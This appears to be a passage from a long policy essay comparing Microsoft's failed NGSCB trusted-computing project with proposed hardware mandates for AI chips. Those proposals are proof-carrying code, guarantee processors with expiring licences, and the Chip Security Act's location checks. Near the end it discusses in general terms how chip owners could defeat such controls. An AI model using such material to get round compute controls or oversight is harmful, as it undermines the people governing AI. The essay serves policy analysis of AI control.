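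The return of the partition suggests that isolation was a good idea that had been impractical. It is weaker evidence about the role of hostility, because critics had less reason to object to Credential Guard. Credential Guard protects a company's passwords from thieves, and a film studio can't use it to control what a customer does with a film.

### Consoles and phones that refuse unapproved code

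Game consoles and the iPhone are more restrictive than NGSCB because they run only software that their makers have approved, but customers bought them anyway. Nintendo has sold more than 150 million Switch consoles, and Apple said in July 2025 that it had shipped three billion iPhones.

Distrust of Microsoft was not enough to make a restrictive product fail. The company's Xbox, which went on sale in November 2001, seven months before the Newsweek article, was much more restrictive than Palladium. Microsoft had the same bad reputation in both markets, but it sold about 24 million Xboxes.

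Buyers judged a console differently from a PC, however. Consoles had never let their owners run whatever they liked, so buyers lost nothing they were used to, and they could keep a PC for everything else. Restrictions could also make the console cheaper. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter in the third edition of the textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that buyers pay more attention to a product's price than to its lifetime cost. A maker can therefore sell the console cheaply and recover the money from games, if it controls which games run. NGSCB offered no such discount, and Microsoft had told PC makers they could charge extra for it.

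The obstacles were different too:

| Product | Did existing programs need rewriting? | Who had to supply the hardware? | Does it refuse unapproved code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSCB, 2003 design | Yes, to get any protection | Several industries, with most parts not yet on sale | No |
| BitLocker | No | Makers of a chip already on sale | No |
| Credential Guard | Only a few | Processor makers, who already did | No |
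| Xbox and iPhone | There were none to rewrite | One company, which chose every part | Yes |

NGSCB is the only product in the table that required both rewritten programs and new parts from several industries, and the only one that Microsoft or Apple failed to release. Refusing unapproved code did not prevent success, since the most restrictive products in the table sold very well.

The four cases and the dates point to the practical obstacles, though four cases can't settle the question. The burden of rewriting software seems to have forced the 2004 redesign, and late hardware and a fixed release date then kept the redesign out of Vista. Hostility probably made Microsoft more cautious, particularly about attestation, and may have discouraged it from trying again after 2007. Biddle would have known more about that effect than any outsider, but a friendlier press probably wouldn't have got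 the nexus into Vista.

### How the critics' forecasts turned out

Anderson and Stallman warned in 2002 that PCs might come to refuse unapproved software. They were mostly wrong about PCs. People can still install Linux on most of them, and the later disputes over Secure Boot and Windows 11's TPM requirement were about startup checks and which PCs could run Windows. Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium* (2003) reprinted a passage in which Schneier feared a future where "our computers are no longer our computers". That describes iPhones better than PCs, because Apple decides what will run on an iPhone, though this happened without Palladium.

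Publishers wanted DRM, as forecast, but did not get it through the security chip, the TPM. In May 2008 Nolan Bushnell, the founder of Atari, predicted that the chip would end the piracy of games. Schneier replied in *TPM to End Piracy* (2008) that there were "lots of ways to hack it". By 2015 Stallman agreed that the TPM had been "a total failure" for DRM, and thought it might never be practical for it. Publishers used other methods. Some streaming services, for example, send their highest-resolution video only to PCs whose graphics hardware protects it.

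Anderson wrote in a 2020 chapter that the fight over copyright was essentially over by 2010, and that "we won", meaning the technology industry. Anderson had taken part in the fight, so this is not a neutral verdict. The chapter's evidence is that power had passed from record companies such as EMI and Universal to companies such as Apple, Spotify and Netflix. People moved from discs to streaming, where a company can stop serving a customer who doesn't pay, so there was much less need for a PC that could protect films from the PC's owner. The privacy problem remained, because a streaming company knows everything its customers watch or listen to.

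Anderson's prediction that Microsoft would use sealed files to lock in Office customers did not come true. The current Office formats became an international standard in 2008, and other programs can read them. He was closer in the 2008 edition of the textbook, where he suggested that software sold as an online service might be the ultimate copy protection, since customers can't buy it outright or keep an old version. The seller might also hold all their data, which would give it "impressive lockin". The 2020 edition says the industry has since adopted this model. Anderson was right that software companies would look for stronger lock-in, but they got it without special hardware in the customer's PC.

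EFF's forecast about attestation has held up best, although it took more than a decade to come true and did so first on phones. Google's service for Android developers, now called Play Integrity, lets an app check whether a phone is running approved software. Some banking apps use it to turn away phones running GrapheneOS, even if the owner installed it to improve security. This led Stallman to change his position, and by 2022 he was writing that the newer TPM 2.0 did support attestation and that the threat described in 2002 had become real.

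Some PC games also use attestation now. Riot Games requires a TPM and Secure Boot to play *Valorant* on Windows 11. In 2025 Activision went further with *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, using a Microsoft cloud service to check remotely that players' PCs have these protections turned on. EFF had listed cheating in games among the problems attestation could solve. Many players probably welcome the check, but someone who prefers to play on Linux may have to install Windows.

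Attestation can also work in the customer's favour, by making a company prove what software it is running. Since 2017 the messaging service Signal has used it to let people find out which of their contacts use Signal without revealing their address books to the company. The phone first checks which program Signal's server is running, and sends the phone numbers only if that program matches published code.

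## What it implies for hardware required to refuse uncertified code

Nobody had to build NGSCB hardware, buy it or write agents for it. In March 2002, three months before the public heard of Palladium, U.S. Senator Ernest Hollings and five colleagues proposed a bill that would have made protection for copyrighted works compulsory. The *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002) covered any hardware or software that copies such works in digital form, plays them, or retrieves them for another device to play. That includes every PC and many programs, such as web browsers.

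The bill gave manufacturers, consumer groups and copyright owners a year to agree on a security standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission would write one. Once the standard was in force, nobody could sell a device without it or knowingly remove it from a device, although devices consumers had already bought were exempt. *Two Views of Copyright Protection* (Long, 2002) reports that a first offence could bring five years in prison. Viewers could still keep personal copies of television programmes, and a copyright owner who blocked those copies might have to pay up to $2,500 for each violation.

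The standard had to carry out the "directions of copyright owners". The bill did not mention certified code, but a PC that runs any program will also run a player that ignores those directions. A PC therefore probably could not have complied without refusing some programs. USENIX's *S. 2048*, a conference slide about the bill, lists open-source players and general-purpose computers as likely to become illegal. Yet the bill also required any software in the standard to be based on open source code, which owners could have read but not lawfully altered on their own machines.

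Record companies and film studios had lobbied for the bill. According to Long, supporters claimed that people were illegally downloading 350,000 films a day. Hollings argued that consumers would not pay for broadband or digital television until there was more to watch, and that copyright owners were holding their work back for fear of piracy.

Most of the computer industry opposed it. Andrew Grove, the chairman of Intel, called it "a bigger threat to America's information technologies industry than the recession". CCIA (2002), a trade association, predicted that it would freeze innovation and do nothing to prevent illegal copying. CDRinfo's *Tech giants pan anti-piracy mandate* reported that Microsoft had joined Intel, IBM and Compaq at a press conference against an earlier draft. In its 2003 FAQ, Microsoft again contrasted NGSCB with proposals for compulsory monitoring systems, and promised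 to "fiercely resist" any attempt to require back doors in its products.

The bill had no companion in the House. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, thought legislating at that point would be "a disaster", according to Next TV's *Leahy*. The last action listed on Legilist, a bill tracker, is the referral to the Commerce Committee, which Hollings himself chaired. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

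In January 2003 the record companies' association and two technology groups said in a joint statement that government technical mandates were not the best way to serve consumers or either industry (BSA, CSPP and RIAA, *Recording, Technology Industries Reach Groundbreaking Agreement on Approach to Digital Content Issues*, 2003). The record companies also promised to oppose bills that required built-in copy protection, according to Pinsent Masons' *Music and IT industry groups agree on copyright strategy*. On a cryptography mailing list, Gilmore (2003) called the statement a "smokescreen" because one of its principles still let the government enforce specifications that industry had developed voluntarily.

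Congress had passed a narrower mandate ten years earlier. Jeweler (2005), in *Copyright Law*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, explains that a 1992 law required digital audio recorders to include a system that let people copy an original recording but not copy the copy. Manufacturers also had to pay royalties on each device. In return, the law protected them and their customers from copyright lawsuits. It did not cover songs on computer hard drives. Hollings asked for much more and offered the computer industry very little in exchange.

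### Checking a proof or a signature

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a mandate with a very different purpose, to prevent people from losing control of advanced AI or using it to cause a catastrophe. All providers of "sufficiently powerful" hardware would have to ensure that their hardware ran only *proof-carrying code*, an idea George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the machine checks the proof before running the program.

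For example, suppose the rule is that a program controlling a medical pump must never request more than 200 millilitres. The program reads a number, x, from a keypad, rejects it if it is above 100, and otherwise requests 2x millilitres. The check might work like this:

1. The developer supplies the program and a proof. The proof states that x is at most 100 when the program makes its request, because the program has already rejected anything larger, and that 2x is therefore at most 200.
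2. The hardware confirms that the proof is about this exact program and the required rule.
3. It checks that every line of the proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules of logic.
4. If every line passes, the program runs. If a line fails, or if there is no proof, the hardware refuses the program.

If someone changes the program to request 3x, the old proof no longer matches it. Nobody can write a valid new proof, because the program could now request 300 millilitres.

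Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for ordinary mathematics that is only 300 lines long. The part of the design that everyone has to trust can therefore be very small, which Microsoft also wanted from the nexus. Anyone could write the program and the proof, even a hostile AI, because it can't prove something false.

Tegmark and Omohundro would also allow the hardware to check an authority's signature on the program's hash, which is much simpler and is roughly what game consoles and iPhones do. But a signature shows only that the authority approved the program. If the authority missed a flaw, the hardware will still run the program.

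Proving that code follows a rule doesn't show that the rule is right. A limit of 200 millilitres, for example, is easy to write down but may be wrong for a child. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is complex, and suggest starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. AI has become much better at proving theorems since 2023, which makes the proofs easier to produce but doesn't settle what the rules should be.

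They also expect that powerful programs meeting their standard will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI would learn a task and then convert what it had learned into ordinary code. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so if the mandate took effect before anyone could convert them this way, the hardware would refuse to run most of the programs people had bought it for.

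Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a new drug. A drug company that breaks the rules risks punishment afterwards, but their scheme would be enforced automatically because the hardware would not run a program without a proof.

### A guard processor for AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more gradual scheme, developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Each AI chip would be sealed in an enclosure with a second processor, called the *guarantee processor*. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all the data and instructions going in and out.

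The guarantee processor could either report what the chip had done or block it from doing something, the same distinction that caused much confusion about Palladium. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer has used more than 20 units of computation to train a model. Three chips contributed 4, 5 and 6 units. Their guarantee processors sign receipts for these amounts and add them up, and the developer sends the regulator a signed statement that the total was below 20. The regulator doesn't learn that the total was 15 or how the training worked. To enforce the limit, the processors would instead block any operation that would take the total above 20.

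An authority could also issue licences that expire. A chip that needed a licence for all its work would stop when the licence ran out, which Petrie and colleagues describe as "effectively a remote off-switch". They consider this the only reliable kind of off-switch, because an owner could block an incoming stop signal. The owner, a government, or a group of governments that all had to agree could set the rules. A chip could also have a basic set of permitted uses that nobody could take away.

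Petrie and colleagues doubt that a chip could check everything by itself. If someone uses an AI system to search for security flaws, the chip can't tell whether they intend to fix the flaws or exploit them. Many safety properties are also too hard to define with the precision an automatic check needs. This is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan depends on precise rules, and it led Petrie and colleagues to treat reporting as a major alternative to refusal.

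Some of this might not require new chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider retrofitting hardware, changing firmware or software, and using the network card as the guarantee processor.

Petrie and colleagues expect the technology to start as a security product. Companies already buy AI chips with attestation and encrypted memory to protect their models and data. Governments could then require these features in some data centres abroad as a condition of exporting chips to them, and might later extend the requirement by international agreement. Gilmore feared something close to this in 2003, that the government would later enforce a voluntary specification. This approach is also a more practical way to begin than Microsoft's, because each stage would be useful even if the next one never happened.

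### What Congress was considering in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a hardware mandate for AI chips that Congress may soon pass. It is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China and would not make the chips refuse any code. Amendment text from August 2025 would give the Commerce Department a year to require exported chips to have a security mechanism "that permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

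The mechanism need not be in the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, would have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that it still had all its chips. Another option was a location check, which could work like this:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
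2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away.

This resembles the start of an attestation, except that the server wants to know where the chip is instead of what it is running.

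The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The week before, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July the Senate's version of the annual defence bill was due to include the act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

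On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach them to the defence bill. None of the three was law yet. In May the Senate had separately passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026), but that bill sets no requirements for the hardware.

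Nvidia argued against stronger controls in an August 2025 blog post by David Reber, its chief security officer. Reber wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that customers abroad would stop trusting American technology. He said a phone's remote-wipe feature was different because the phone's owner controls it. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip designed to give the government access to the keys, as a government scheme that went wrong.

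These are good arguments against an off switch, but they are weaker against a location check, which doesn't need one. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Faisal reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its processor-tracking software.

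The proposals differ a great deal in what they would require:

| Proposal | What the hardware would do | Would it refuse code? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollings bill, 2002 | Carry out copyright owners' directions | Probably, on a PC | Lapsed |
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | Check a proof or signature before running a program | Yes | No law |
| Petrie and colleagues, 2025 | Report what an AI chip does, or enforce rules | Optional | No law |
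| Chip Security Act | Help to verify a chip's location, unless audits do so | No | Due to join the defence bill |

### How a mandate changes the obstacles

Some of NGSCB's problems would be much smaller under a law about AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing for AI, because it could focus on large data centres. Relatively few companies own these, they employ their own engineers, and most of their accelerators train or run AI models. A law about PCs would affect more than a billion machines, whose owners include schoolchildren and hospitals and run many kinds of programs.

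Old software is the most obvious problem for PCs. NGSCB let existing programs run, whereas hardware that refuses uncertified code would stop them until somebody got them certified. A small firm may depend on an accounting program whose maker closed ten years ago, and nobody would be left to apply for certification. This would be less of a problem for companies that own data centres, because they still maintain most of the software they use.

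However, AI developers change their code constantly. A signature covers one exact version, so every change would need a new signature. NGSCB had a similar problem, because a patched agent could not open its old files. If a laboratory made 50 changes a day and approval took two days, about 100 versions would always be waiting for approval. Counting computation, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, avoids this problem because the guarantee processor doesn't need to identify the program. Proofs could also avoid it if AI can produce them as fast as the code.

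A mandate would help most with coordination among hardware makers, because a legal deadline gives them all the same reason to start. Coordination is already easier for AI accelerators, because Nvidia designs the processors, much of the networking equipment and the basic software.

Coordination among governments would be harder, because a country that can make its own chips could leave out the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect that an international agreement would require monitoring chip factories and keeping a register of powerful AI chips, neither of which Microsoft had to arrange.

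If the law required the hardware, weak demand would no longer prevent adoption, but buyers would still have to pay for it. The companies affected can also lobby against the law. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose Banks's earlier chip bill. A government can reduce this opposition by offering something in return. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing chips with the protections to be exported to more countries, which would give a chip maker new customers. The 1992 law on audio recorders contained a similar bargain.

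A mandate would make the loss of owner control much worse. NGSCB let owners turn the protection off or decline to attest, but a mandate would have to remove both options, because owners could use them to ignore it. It would also have to rule out EFF's owner override, which would defeat its purpose. Losing this control matters less for a cloud company than for a person with one PC, but the mandate would still give a great deal of power to whoever sets the rules.

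In 2003, Anderson imagined a president with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off all the PCs there, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. He admitted to exaggerating slightly, and NGSCB had no such button, but a chip that stops working without a fresh licence from Washington would come much closer to one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, which would help, although the states would first have to agree to give up control.

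The methods that protected privacy in NGSCB would not suit many of these laws. Direct anonymous attestation hides which machine is answering, but an official looking for smuggled chips needs to identify the machine. Identifying home PCs this way would revive the dispute over Intel's serial number. Data-centre owners are more likely to worry about trade secrets, and the receipts described above could keep most of those private. An early form of Petrie and colleagues' idea would have let authorities enforce rules without knowing who owned the chips or where they were. They gave up this anonymity for the first versions, partly because inspectors would need the chips' addresses to examine them in person.

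Anderson's warning that volunteers could not afford certification applies much better to a PC that refuses uncertified code than it did to NGSCB. A university group might not be able to pay for certification that a large AI company could easily afford.

If hardware checked proofs instead of signatures, people would no longer have to trust a certifier's opinion of each program, but they would still have to trust whoever wrote the rules and whoever built the hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and having experts from other countries take sample chips apart to check that they match it. That should convince a suspicious buyer more than Microsoft's promise to publish the source code of the nexus, because that code would have contained no information about the chip.

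### Whether a law would have saved NGSCB

People who expect a mandate to fail can point out that NGSCB demanded much less, had the support of Microsoft, Intel and AMD, and still did not ship. A compulsory scheme would require the same work on programs and hardware. Some of those companies would probably oppose it, as they opposed Hollings's bill, which never passed.

This argument assumes that the same obstacles would stop both schemes. A main reason NGSCB stalled was that every company could wait for another to act, and a law would remove that choice. Strictness isn't necessarily a disadvantage either, since consoles and iPhones refuse unapproved code and sell very well. The Hollings bill is better evidence, but mainly about PCs. It would have burdened one large industry to protect another's income, whereas the chip bills of 2026 have bipartisan support and a national security rationale.

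The opposite view is that NGSCB failed because no mandate required it. Keyboard makers, chip makers and software companies would have started work if they had known that every new PC had to include it. Nobody would have had to persuade a bank to be the first customer, and Microsoft could not have postponed the project to finish Longhorn. On this view, a mandate suits AI accelerators even better, because there are fewer companies to organise and their customers can afford the cost.

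The dates in Hollings's bill give a rough test of whether the hardware would have been ready. If Congress had passed the bill on the day he introduced it and the industries had failed to agree on a standard, the FCC would have had until March 2003 to determine that they had failed, another month to begin writing its own standard, and a year to finish it. The standard would have taken effect a year later, making it illegal to sell devices that didn't comply from about April 2005, the month in which Microsoft postponed most of NGSCB. Intel's new processor features were still two years away. Chip makers would probably have worked faster under a legal deadline, but if they had missed it, either the law would have had to change or PC sales would have had to stop.

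A mandate based on the 2003 design would also have required encrypted keyboards, a part of the design that Microsoft decided to revise within a year. A regulator would have needed a new round of rulemaking to make the same change. The law would not have made programs easier to divide, and the bank with 30 programs to rewrite would have had to pay for the work whether or not it thought the protection was worth the money.

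The case for a mandate therefore seems right about hardware makers but not about software. It is strongest for rules that leave most AI software unchanged, such as a location check or a limit on total computation, and weakest for requiring every program to carry a proof, which would mean replacing most current AI systems. The partition in Windows 10 needed no mandate because suitable processors were already common. Petrie and colleagues are counting on something similar by building on security features that AI companies already want.

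### An owner with a reason to break it

NGSCB was not designed to withstand hardware attacks by the computer's owner. But if hardware is required to refuse uncertified code, the owner becomes the most likely attacker. The owner has physical access to the chip, as much time as needed, and possibly a government's help.

The motive to defeat the restrictions can also be much stronger for AI chips than for films. Someone who defeated the protection on a rented film would have saved a few dollars. If a company had 10,000 smuggled AI chips worth $30,000 each, removing the restrictions on all of them for $3 million would add only 1% to their $300 million cost. Anderson expected in 2003 that "really serious, well funded opponents" could still break a security chip even after manufacturers moved it inside the main processor.

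Attackers with physical access have already defeated attestation hardware that is in use today. A signed report from such a machine therefore cannot prove that its owner hasn't tampered with it, even if attestation remains good protection against a virus.

Both AI proposals depend on better hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest surrounding it with sensors for conditions such as temperature, magnetic fields and pressure, and erasing the keys if anyone tampers with it. They would like a proof that the sensors can detect every physically possible attack, but list this as a research problem. They also warn that an attacker could trigger the defences to disable the machine. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that can withstand attack by a determined state, but say that this could take several years and that early versions may have to be less secure.

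Data centres have one advantage over homes in that inspectors can visit them. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with seals, cameras, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that these simple methods might make the special hardware unnecessary if governments trusted each other enough. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act already allowed for this, because a company could comply by having someone count the chips.
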